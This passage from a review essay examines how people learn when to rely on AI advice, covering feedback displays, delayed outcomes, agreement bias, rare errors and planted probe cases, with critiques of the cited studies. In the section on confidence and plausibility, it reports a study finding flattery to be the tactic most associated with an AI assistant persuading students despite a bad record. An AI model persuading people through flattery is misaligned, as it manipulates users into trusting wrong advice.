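Luck could produce this pattern even if the tutorial had no effect. Suppose that everyone would get 57% of such questions right in the long run, and that everyone guesses they got three out of six. Those who get four or more right will count as underrating themselves, with an average score of about 74%. Those who get two or fewer right will count as overrating themselves, with an average of about 29%. On the next six questions, both groups will average 57%, so the first group will seem to have got worse and the second to have improved, as in the experiment. Luck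 especially affects relative self-reliance, because the AI was wrong on only two questions in each set.

He and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison only among people who had the tutorial. Without the same comparison for people who had no tutorial, they can't separate learning from luck. When they compared everyone's last six answers with and without the tutorial, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. They think the benefits for some participants cancelled out the harm to others, but we would expect the same result if the tutorial had little effect on anyone.

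They also found that people whose self-assessment became less inflated improved most, with a correlation of −0.77 among those who had overrated themselves. But some of this correlation comes from arithmetic, because they defined self-assessment as a person's estimated score minus their actual score. Someone who keeps estimating their score as four and goes from two right answers to four will show a fall in overestimation and a rise in accuracy, even if their view of themselves hasn't changed.

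The experiment is better evidence that tutorials can correct self-assessment than that correcting it helps or harms reliance. The possible harm still matters for the design of summaries, because a display that reports only the person's accuracy, like the one in the Sydney students' second experiment, corrects their belief about their own accuracy but not their belief about the AI's.

### Showing both track records

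*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested a display that compared the person's record with the AI's. Its 108 participants chose which of two meals would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, they chose alone, could change their choice after seeing the AI's, and then saw one of six kinds of additional support before choosing a final time. One group of 18 saw a chart of how often they and the AI had been right on earlier questions. Other groups saw support such as explanations, confidence figures or questions to reflect on.

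The chart did not help people distinguish right advice from wrong advice. The difference between how often they followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong shrank slightly, though not significantly, and Chen and colleagues say that people still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Accuracy seemed to improve, but that result was also inconclusive (p = 0.09). One participant wrote that the chart "helped give me a visual 'faith' in the AI".

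Eighteen people are too few to settle the matter, and the paper's text and tables also seem to swap the chart with the reflective questions in several places. In the text, for example, trust fell significantly with the questions and less with the chart, while the tables show the reverse. The finding about reliance might be mislabelled too.

Even if the finding is correct, it may not be a failure. Across all six groups, people working alone chose the better meal about 65% of the time, and the AI did so about 78% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI was right in 70% of cases. Before they saw any additional support, people switched to the AI's answer in 42% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 46% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. They were no better than chance at telling these cases apart, so they would have done best to follow the AI every time.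 If a chart showing the AI well ahead leads people to follow it more often, they will also follow it more when it is wrong.

Like any overall score, the chart can't show which recommendations to reject. In the same experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence and an estimate of their own chance of being right for each case did become significantly better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

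### Feedback to people at work

The clothing retailer Zara uses software to recommend prices in its clearance sales, but the manager responsible for each country can overrule it. In a 2008 pilot, the software raised clearance revenue by nearly 6%. When Zara introduced it more widely, many managers ignored its recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed seven clearance campaigns over several years. It found that in the winter of 2010, managers accepted 61% of the software's recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in countries where franchises ran them.

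Managers often overrode the software by cutting prices it had recommended keeping. Before they had the software, they cut prices whenever stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. They still tended to do this, although the software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some items unsold. A manager who judged an override by whether the stock sold out would consider it a success even if it had lost money. So feedback has to measure results by the right standard, in this case revenue, or it will reinforce people's mistakes.

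Zara changed the display twice to draw attention to revenue. From the summer of 2011, managers could see the revenue they had earned so far from each group of products, as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. From the summer of 2012, they could also see their own figure from the same week of the previous year.

The first change had no clear effect. After the second, acceptance in franchise countries rose by 9 to 10 percentage points relative to countries with Zara-owned stores. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that managers couldn't make sense of the revenue figure until they had something to compare it with. Similarly, the Sydney students in the second experiment saw their own score on hard images without the algorithm's score beside it.

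Zara made both changes for all countries at once, so this wasn't a randomised trial. The comparison is valid only if acceptance in the two kinds of country would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Acceptance also seems to have risen most, by an estimated 15 points, among the franchise managers who had accepted the fewest prices before the second change, and to have fallen by 5 points among those who had accepted the most. As with the logic questions, some movement like this is likely whenever researchers group people by an earlier score.

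The display also fell well short of a reliance summary. It showed how a group of products was selling, but not how the prices managers had changed performed compared with those they had accepted. A manager whose revenue had risen since last year couldn't tell whether the overrides had helped, or had hurt and the accepted prices had made up for it. The evidence from Zara supports giving people a benchmark, but it doesn't show what happens when workers learn how their own overrides turned out.

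Using workers' knowledge in a recommendation can also reduce how often they override it. In a field experiment at a beverage vending machine business, workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice, but became more willing once it took their own forecasts into account.

Employers who introduce reliance summaries must also decide who will see them, because a summary meant to help workers follow good advice could discourage them from following it if their manager receives a copy. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. They could win a longer contract if an evaluator gave good feedback. Workers took the AI's advice less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and they performed worse as a result. Almog didn't test summaries that also showed whether each choice was right, which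 might reassure workers that following good advice won't count against them.

### Letting software learn when to rely on the AI

A person sees only their own cases and may need well over a hundred to notice a useful pattern in the AI's errors. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a way for software to learn from the results of everyone's decisions and tell each user whether to rely on the AI in the case at hand.

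A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the payoff of each choice. A contextual bandit also uses information about the situation, which in this proposal includes the details of the case, the person's first opinion, the AI's opinion and the decision the person is leaning towards. The bandit estimates which answer would earn the highest reward and compares each opinion with that answer. For example, if an endoscopist thinks a growth is one type, the AI classifies it as another and the bandit's estimate matches the AI's, the software signals that the AI's opinion deserves trust in this case.

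One of the three versions that Henrique and Santos tried, called LinUCB, gives each possible answer this score:

Score = θᵀx + √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is the list of facts about the situation and θ is a list of weights learned from earlier rewards, so the first term is the predicted reward. The matrix A records the situations in which the algorithm has already chosen that answer. The second term is large when the present situation is unlike those, and it shrinks as the record grows. The algorithm picks the answer with the highest score, so it sometimes picks an answer because it has rarely tried it in similar situations. The other two versions used a decision tree and a small neural network.

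They measure miscalibrated trust as the reward lost through following the wrong opinions:

Distance from calibrated trust = highest possible total reward − reward actually earned

By this measure, any wrong decision counts as misplaced trust, even if nobody could have foreseen the result. Guo and colleagues' framework instead compares people with a decision-maker who knows only what can be learned from the cases.

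Henrique and Santos replayed decisions from three earlier studies in 100 random orders and calculated what the bandit's answers would have earned. They estimated an improvement of 10% to 38%. The table converts some of their totals into accuracy or average points.

| Decisions replayed | AI alone | Person with AI | Best bandit | Worst bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether speed daters wanted to meet again (one of three groups) | 70% right | 64% right | 94% right | 40% right |
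| Risk that a released defendant would break the terms of release (one of three groups) | 60 points | 58 points | 68 points | 50 points |
| Diagnosing growths in colonoscopy videos | 87% right | 85% right | 96% right | 75% right |

A different version performed best in each row, and in every row the worst version performed worse than the AI alone. Someone choosing a version in advance couldn't count on getting the results in the fourth column. Henrique and Santos recommend testing the options on earlier or simulated data first.

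The gains may also be weak evidence about learning when to trust an AI, because the winning bandit in the second row, a decision tree, may have ignored both the defendant and the AI. Its total was identical in all 100 random orders, and in each of the three groups it was an exact multiple of 100. This would happen if it had given every defendant a risk of 0%, earning 100 points for each one who complied and none for the others. The scoring favoured such extreme answers because points depended on absolute error.

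In the third row, 21 endoscopists made 8,619 diagnoses from 504 videos, so each growth came up about 17 times. After the first few times, the bandit might have used details such as the AI's confidence to match a growth to an answer it had already learned. That usually wouldn't work for real patients, whose growths would be new. The speed-dating results may have the same weakness, since the AI was right in exactly 70% of decisions in all three groups, which could mean that participants judged the same few profiles.

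No one used the signal while making a decision, so it is unclear whether people would follow it. Users would have to judge two systems instead of one, and might overrely on the second as easily as on the first. The bandit also learns nothing until it receives a reward. Henrique and Santos assume that an accurate reward arrives immediately after every decision, but acknowledge that in practice it may be late, unreliable or missing.

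## When outcomes arrive late or not at all

Henrique and Santos' software needs a reward after every decision, and participants in most of the experiments so far learned the correct answer within seconds. Many real decisions take far longer to judge. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking as examples.

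Delay isn't the only obstacle. A result can have so many causes that nobody can pin a failure on the advice, as when a student whom the AI recommended drops out because of an illness. Other questions never get settled at all, such as whether an essay deserved a higher mark. Patience helps only with delay. (A college that rejects an applicant will never see how the applicant would have done, but there the decision itself hides the outcome.)

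### The cost of waiting

Suppose someone makes 20 decisions a day with an AI's help, and each result takes 60 days to arrive. They will have made 1,200 decisions before they see the first result. If they disagree with the AI in a third of cases, as people did in Berger and colleagues' datasets, they will have disagreed with it 400 times. When people in those datasets disagreed with the AI, their accuracy would have been about 10 percentage points higher if they had always accepted its advice. At that rate, the person makes about 40 avoidable errors before any feedback could reveal the problem.

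After the first 60 days, results arrive at 20 a day, as fast as they would have without the delay. Noticing a pattern that requires 150 cases would take about 8 days with immediate results and 68 with delayed ones. But each time the person changes how they use the AI, they must wait another 60 days before they can see whether it helped, so trying several policies in turn is very slow.

People also learn less from a late result if they have forgotten the case, because they can no longer connect the result with a cue such as the AI's stated confidence. The table extends the earlier example from Li and Steyvers' model, in which the AI is wrong after reporting 90% confidence, to someone who has forgotten that figure by the time the result arrives. That person can change their baseline trust, here by the same amount as someone who remembers the figure, but not the weight they give to the AI's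 confidence.

| AI's stated confidence | Estimated chance it is right, before | After the error, confidence remembered | After the error, confidence forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 76% | 88% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| 10% | 29% | 43% | 25% |

When a confident recommendation turns out to be wrong, a person who has forgotten how confident the AI was trusts it slightly less across the board, instead of becoming warier of confident recommendations in particular. People who have forgotten why they overrode the AI may also try to work out the reason after learning the outcome, when it is easy to settle on one that fits. Software could avoid both problems by recording the person's first answer, the AI's answer and confidence, and a one-line reason for the decision, then showing them next to the outcome.

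Few studies have directly tested delayed feedback on AI advice. Researchers usually compare immediate feedback with none, as does most research on human advisers, so nobody can say with confidence how much feedback still helps when it arrives 60 days later, or even an hour later. Groups without feedback do show how people behave during the wait, because people waiting for their first result have no feedback either.

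### Results with many causes

Suppose a good recommendation leads to success 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, with luck and other people's actions deciding the rest. An AI that gives good recommendations 80% of the time will then produce successes in 56% of cases, and one that gives them 60% of the time will produce successes in 52%. The 20-point gap in how often the recommendations are good becomes a 4-point gap in success rates, which would take about 30 times as many results to detect.

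A single failure is weak evidence of bad advice. When a recommendation from the better AI ends in failure, there is still a 73% chance that it was a good one, so someone who drops the AI after such a failure is mostly reacting to bad luck.

Even a large number of results can mislead if other causes of those results are correlated with the advice. If a college gives extra tutoring to students the AI rates highly, those students may do well even if the ratings are worthless. To test the ratings, the college would have to compare students who got the same tutoring but different ratings.

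### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People who can't see outcomes can still see whether an adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, show why this can be a reasonable guide. On a two-option question, if a is the person's accuracy, b is the adviser's and they err independently, then:

Rate of agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

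A person and an adviser agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the person is right 71% of the time, an adviser with 80% accuracy will agree in about 63% of cases, and one with 60% accuracy in about 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only about an 8-point difference in agreement. If the person is guessing, every adviser agrees half the time, so agreement doesn't show which adviser is more accurate.

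Counting agreements also makes good advisers look worse than they are. If a person is right 71% of the time, even a perfect adviser would agree with them only 71% of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people correct for this by giving more weight to agreement when they feel sure. If someone is 95% sure of an answer, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, but if they are guessing, they learn almost nothing from the disagreement. An adviser who agrees whenever the person is sure but often disagrees when they are guessing may well be better than one who agrees more often overall.

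To test whether people can learn this way, Pescetelli and Yeung showed 46 people two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asked which held more. Participants gave an answer and stated their confidence, heard one of four recorded advisers, and answered again. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

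Accurate advisers influenced participants more, as did advisers whose confidence tracked their accuracy, and feedback made no significant difference to either effect. But with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. In the group without feedback, trust ratings didn't clearly separate accurate advisers from inaccurate ones (p = 0.07), although people's revised answers did.

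The studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites this work as evidence that people can sometimes adapt to an adviser's quality without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses are much less accurate than their own. Such advisers are easy to judge, because anyone who knows a little about the subject can often recognize a very bad guess.

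*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) examined which adviser people choose to hear from. In nine experiments with a total of 360 people, participants got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose between them before each piece of advice. Some participants judged dots, and others answered questions about the dates of historical events. The table shows how often they picked the adviser named first, with asterisks marking rates that differ significantly from 50%.

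| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57%* | 45% | 67%* |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61%* | 63%* | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83%* |

The agreement formula helps explain the first row. In the dots task, participants were right 71% of the time and had 60 trials with each adviser. Without feedback, someone who just counted agreements would have identified the more accurate adviser about 83% of the time. In the dates task, participants were right 59% of the time and had 15 trials with each adviser, so the same method would have worked only about 58% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

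In the last row, people without feedback had no preference on average between the accurate adviser and the agreeing one, though some always picked one and some always picked the other. This doesn't fit the idea that people simply count agreements, because they would then have preferred the agreeing adviser. With feedback, most people clearly preferred the accurate adviser. The difference in accuracy was easy to see, since the accurate adviser's dates were off by 4 years on average and the agreeing adviser's by 16.

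### When the person and the AI share an error

The agreement formula assumes that the person and the adviser make their mistakes independently. Suppose a recruiter overrates applicants from famous universities and judges 70 of 100 applicants correctly. One hiring tool learned from past recruiters' decisions and picked up the same bias. Another learned from how well employees later performed.

| | Tool trained on past decisions | Tool trained on job performance |
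|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the recruiter is right (70 cases) | 55 | 55 |
| Agrees when the recruiter is wrong (30 cases) | 25 | 5 |
| Total agreement | 80% | 60% |
| Tool's accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Recruiter's accuracy when the tool agrees | 69% | 92% |
| Recruiter's accuracy when the tool disagrees | 75% | 38% |

A recruiter who chose the tool that agreed with them more often would choose the worse one. They would also feel reassured each time it agreed, although they are slightly less likely to be right when it agrees than when it disagrees. The better tool is useful because it disagrees in most of the cases where the recruiter is wrong.

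These proportions come from Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, in which another 46 people judged dots with advisers who had these profiles, among others. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed how often an adviser agreed with them, not how often the adviser was right. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, but people still gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more. Unlike the ratings, participants' revised answers were influenced somewhat more by accurate advisers than by inaccurate ones even without feedback, though the evidence for this was borderline (p = 0.05).

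### Agreement with an AI

Lu and Yin tested whether people judge an AI in the same way. In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. For each case, the workers gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and answered again, but never learned the result. Lu and Yin chose the first 20 cases because people tend to feel sure about them. Depending on the worker's group, the model matched the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three models were right in 70% of them. To lower agreement without changing accuracy, Lu and Yin reversed predictions in pairs, making one right prediction wrong and one wrong prediction right.

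Everyone then judged the same ten difficult cases with the same model predictions. People whose model had always matched the majority switched to its answer more often than those whose model had rarely done so, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought it was more accurate. They relied on it more both when it was right and when it was wrong, so agreement had raised their trust without helping them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

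Another 466 people did the same task but learned the model's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, after the first 20 cases. Agreement then no longer had a significant overall effect on how much they relied on the model, but the accuracy figure did. This is close to a test of late feedback, since the information came after 20 decisions, as a single number. But no group got results case by case, so the experiment can't show what difference the delay made.

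People may also have learned something about their own accuracy from the model's accuracy figure. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone who agrees with it in half of the cases must have an accuracy between 30% and 70%, and someone who agrees with it in 80% of the cases must have an accuracy between 60% and 100%. Lu and Yin similarly suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model came to doubt their own ability. This could explain why, among those told the model was 80% accurate, people who had agreed with it more tended to rely on it less, although that difference wasn't significant.

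Not every experiment has found that agreement increases reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether defendants would be rearrested. In ten hard cases, the algorithm matched participants' own answers once, five times or nine times, depending on their group. In later cases, people who had seen nine matches relied on the algorithm no more than the others did. Without feedback, there was weak evidence that five matches led to more reliance than one.

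The choice of cases may explain the difference. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt sure, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people were likely to be unsure. If people weight agreement by their own confidence, as Pescetelli and Yeung suggest, agreement on cases where they are unsure should have little effect on trust. Lu and Yin's third experiment only partly supports this. High-confidence disagreements lowered reliance, but only among people who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about. Lu and Yin also excluded 94 of the 402 participants because they had agreed with the model too often for a fair comparison between groups, which weakens the benefit of random assignment.

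In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, agreement did raise people's confidence in their own ability when they received no feedback. Those whose answers the algorithm had matched five times were 0.38 points more confident on a five-point scale than those with one match. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. An AI that makes the same errors as someone could therefore make them more confident in their wrong answers, even if they don't come to rely on it more.

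### Confidence and plausibility

People also judge advice by how confident the adviser sounds. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, advisers had more influence when they said they were sure, with or without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung also describe work by Sah and colleagues, who found that advisers who were confident but wrong damaged their reputations when people could easily get feedback. When feedback was harder to get, confident advisers had more influence regardless of accuracy.

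Plausibility is a better guide for people who know enough to spot a bad argument. For others, how plausible advice seems may depend more on how well the adviser argues or how pleasant the conversation is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that a bad record didn't make an assistant less persuasive unless students got feedback. Across its experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

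### Practising on old cases

If outcomes are late but do arrive, an organisation can use past cases with known outcomes. Lu and Yin suggest having people decide these cases and then telling them how they did. At 20 cases an hour, someone could see 150 outcomes in a working day instead of waiting 68 days. The AI's errors in those cases need to resemble its errors in current work, or people will learn to trust it too much or too little.

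*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more active kind of practice, in which people looked for faults in the AI's advice. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict and highlighted words to explain it. They judged two sets of ten reviews, and the AI judged eight correctly in each set. Between the sets, three groups "debugged" the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected the highlighting where they thought it was misleading and said whether the verdict was right, then learned whether it was and which corrections they had missed. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

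Debugging improved neither people's estimates of the AI's accuracy nor their reliance on it, contrary to what He and colleagues expected. This table shows the averages for all three debugging groups and for the group that saw the AI's worst cases first.

| | All debugging groups: before | After | Worst cases first: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
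| Switched to the AI's answer after a disagreement | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so accepting fewer of its corrections made people less accurate. He and colleagues think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early left people with a bad impression of it. The researchers had made the AI wrong in half of the practice cases to encourage a critical attitude, so anyone who took those cases as typical would have badly underrated it.

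Two results count against this explanation. He and colleagues found no significant difference in how reliance changed across the four groups, including the control group, so the decline could have come from tiredness or something else that affected everyone. Averaged over the four groups, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy also barely changed, from 5.81 right answers out of ten to 5.79. They had underrated it from the start. The experiment gives no reason to use this kind of debugging in place of outcomes, but it's only weak evidence that debugging does harm.

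### Early signs and expert review

When old cases don't help, an early sign of the outcome might. A lender could look at missed payments in the first three months instead of waiting years to see who defaults. Suppose the early sign matches the final outcome 80% of the time, and that in 100 disagreements the AI is right 70 times and the person 30 times. Judged by the early sign, the AI would appear to be right about 62 times and the person about 38. The person would still learn that the AI is the better judge, but the margin would look smaller than it is.

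This works only if the early sign and the AI make different mistakes. An AI trained to predict early missed payments would look more accurate by that measure than it is at predicting defaults. Criminal justice has a similar problem. Fogliato and colleagues had people and algorithms predict rearrest because researchers can observe it, but they warn that rearrest is an imperfect guide to reoffending and that the data are heavily biased. Feedback on rearrests could improve someone's predictions of whom the police will arrest without improving their predictions of who will commit a crime.

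Experts can also review past decisions and allow for other causes that the result alone doesn't show. For example, a panel might conclude that admitting a student was sensible even though the student later fell ill. For questions that never get settled, expert opinion may be the only standard available. But reviewers can share the original decision-maker's errors, and may also be swayed by the AI's answer if they see it first. They should therefore judge each case before seeing either the decision-maker's answer or the AI's.

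Reviewers also need to check cases where the person and the AI agreed. In the recruitment example, the recruiter and the biased tool were both wrong about the same 25 of 100 applicants. A panel that reviewed only their disagreements would miss all 25.

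## When the AI is rarely wrong

Even when outcomes arrive promptly, a very accurate AI gives people few errors to learn from. An AI that is right 70% of the time is wrong about three times in ten, while one that is right 99% of the time may make no mistakes for weeks. During those weeks, someone who accepts every answer without checking it does as well as someone who checks them all.

### How many cases it takes

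Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases and its errors occur independently. The chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − e)ⁿ. A person has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error once that figure falls to 5%, which happens when:

n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − e)

| AI's error rate | Cases for a 50% chance of seeing an error | Cases for a 95% chance | Outcomes needed to tell this error rate from one half as high |
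|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 | about 110 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | about 240 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | about 500 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | about 2,600 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | about 26,000 |

A person who handles 20 cases a day and learns the outcome of every one sees the outcomes of 59 cases in three working days, 299 in three weeks and 2,995 in about seven months.

By the same formula, a true error rate of up to about 3 ÷ n is still plausible after n cases without an error, because an AI with that error rate would produce such a run 5% of the time. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) For example, someone who has seen 100 right answers in a row can't rule out an error rate of 3%.

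The last column concerns a harder task, which is judging how accurate the AI is. To tell whether an AI is 95% accurate or only 90%, a person needs about this many outcomes:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 240

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The calculation treats 90% as a fixed benchmark. Comparing two AIs whose accuracy is unknown would take about 435 outcomes from each.

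To learn where the AI fails, people need 240 outcomes for each type of case. If one type makes up a tenth of the work, collecting that many takes about 2,400 cases.

This ignorance matters little if the errors are minor. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, someone who always follows it would gain only one percentage point of accuracy from being able to tell perfectly when it is wrong. The ignorance matters much more when a single error can do great harm, as when a doctor misses a cancer.

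### Learning about rare events from experience

People who learn about a risk from experience tend to act as if rare events were rarer than they are. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The others had to discover them by clicking two buttons, each of which drew a result from one of the gambles. They could click for as long as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for money.

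One of the choices resembles deciding whether to check an AI's answers. Students could lose 3 points for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise lose nothing. The certain loss is like the effort of checking every answer, and the gamble is like accepting them all unchecked. The certain loss is slightly smaller than the gamble's average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience.

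Small samples explain much of this. Across all the problems, students typically drew about 15 times in total, or seven times per button. An event with a probability of 10% has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. Even in larger samples, more people see such an event too rarely than too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, 392 will see it less often than expected and 323 will see it more often. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. All 12 students who had seen too few of the large losses took the gamble described above, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen at least as many as expected.

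Recent draws also influenced choices more than earlier ones. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into two halves, the average result in the second half predicted 75% of final choices, while the average in the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes a person has seen, so it has little influence even on someone who has seen many.

Researchers disagree about how much of the effect remains after accounting for unlucky samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's suggestion that sampling error explains the effect, but argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The answer affects what kind of feedback would help. If small samples are the whole problem, a summary of the AI's record over thousands of other people's cases should solve it. If people also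 discount rare errors they have seen, they may need a reminder just before they decide.

### Before and after the first error

Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and all its errors fall in one recognisable type of case that makes up 2% of the work. It gets half of those cases right, while the person working alone would get 90% right. The person should overrule the AI whenever the two disagree on a case of this type. But there is a 37% chance that the AI will make no errors in the first 100 cases, and a person who has seen only correct advice has no reason to treat this type differently. They will overrely on the AI when it makes its first error, even if they have carefully tracked its results.

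When an AI is rarely wrong, its first error reveals very little, because one mistake can't show whether the AI is weak on this type of case or worse in general than it seemed. A Bayesian learner who started with almost no opinion and saw 100 successes would lower their estimate of its accuracy from about 99% to 98%. Someone who uses the error-correction rule with a learning rate of 0.3 would drop from almost 100% to 70%. If that person is right 80% of the time alone, they will prefer their own judgment for the next two cases, although the AI is still much more likely to be right. After ten more successes, their trust will be back at 99%, and the error will have almost no effect on it. Weighting recent cases heavily can therefore cause overreliance before an error and underreliance just after it.

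The size of the drop may depend on which case the AI gets wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged an AI less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. Failure at an easy task is more surprising and may be better evidence of a general fault, though an AI can fail at things people find easy and still be excellent at the rest of the job.

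### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Someone who checks an accurate AI's answers is looking for rare errors, much like a radiologist reading screening scans. People often miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed 51% of targets at a frequency of 10%. Adding reviewers and taking the majority view raised the miss rate, as it will whenever each reviewer misses more than half of the targets.

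Outcome feedback could add to the problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift toward this answer was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeated confirmation that nothing was there strengthens the habit of saying so. For an AI's user, the equivalent would be repeated confirmation that the AI was right.

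The comparison is between different experiments, so something other than feedback could explain the difference. The average may also be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. But a few direct comparisons support the result. In a road-hazard task that Caruso and colleagues describe, Song and Wolfe found the bias only when they gave feedback. Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, although all six estimates came from one publication.

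Leaning towards acceptance is also partly sensible. Suppose a warning sign, such as an odd explanation, accompanies 80% of an AI's errors and 10% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, an answer with this sign has a 77% chance of being wrong. That chance falls to 30% if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and to about 7% if it is wrong 1% of the time. On its own, the sign is reason enough to reject a yes-or-no answer only in the first case. With a very accurate AI, it can still justify a closer look, provided that an error would be worse than the time lost to checking.

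### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can give people more errors to learn from by planting cases with known answers in their ordinary work and telling them afterwards how they did. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested probe trials without an AI. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real trials contained a T, and students got no feedback on them. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 probe trials, which all contained a T, and circled the T after the student had answered. This raised the overall share of trials with a T from 10% to 25%. With the probes, students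 found more of the Ts in the real trials, with hardly any more false alarms.

When students had to look for either a T or an O, planted trials that contained only one of the letters did not make them better at finding the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at items resembling the letter used in most of the planted trials, which may explain why. A person who learns from planted errors in one type of case may therefore be no more alert to errors in another.

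A fourth experiment randomly assigned about half of its 81 students to receive feedback on the planted trials. For the letter that appeared in most of those trials, the share of real targets that students found rose from 71% to 79%, and the overall gain did not differ significantly between the groups. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted trials work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because the students who received it found more targets overall (75% against 68%). Those averages include a block with no planted trials, in which neither group got feedback, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the students in the two groups.

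### Two wrong recommendations

Planted errors can also measure how much someone overrelies on an AI. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately worsening an AI's output to find users who follow advice that is worse than their own judgment. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) tried something similar with 147 people, who had 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles about which medicine to give to sick aliens. In the first ten minutes, the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong on every fourth puzzle.

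The researchers divided participants into a more and a less overreliant half. They could place people in the correct half 92% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, using answers to just two probe questions, which took about six minutes to reach. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, because almost anyone may follow the AI on a hard puzzle.

Swaroop and colleagues describe this as predicting overreliance on later questions, but the measure they predicted covered the whole first half of the session and seems to have included the probes. At the pace people worked, they would have seen only about seven poor recommendations in that time, including the two probes, so the overlap would have made overreliance easier to predict. The 92% also appears to apply only to the best of four kinds of probe, which about a quarter of participants saw. The result supports a quick, rough sorting of people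 within one session, but it doesn't show how they would behave a month later.

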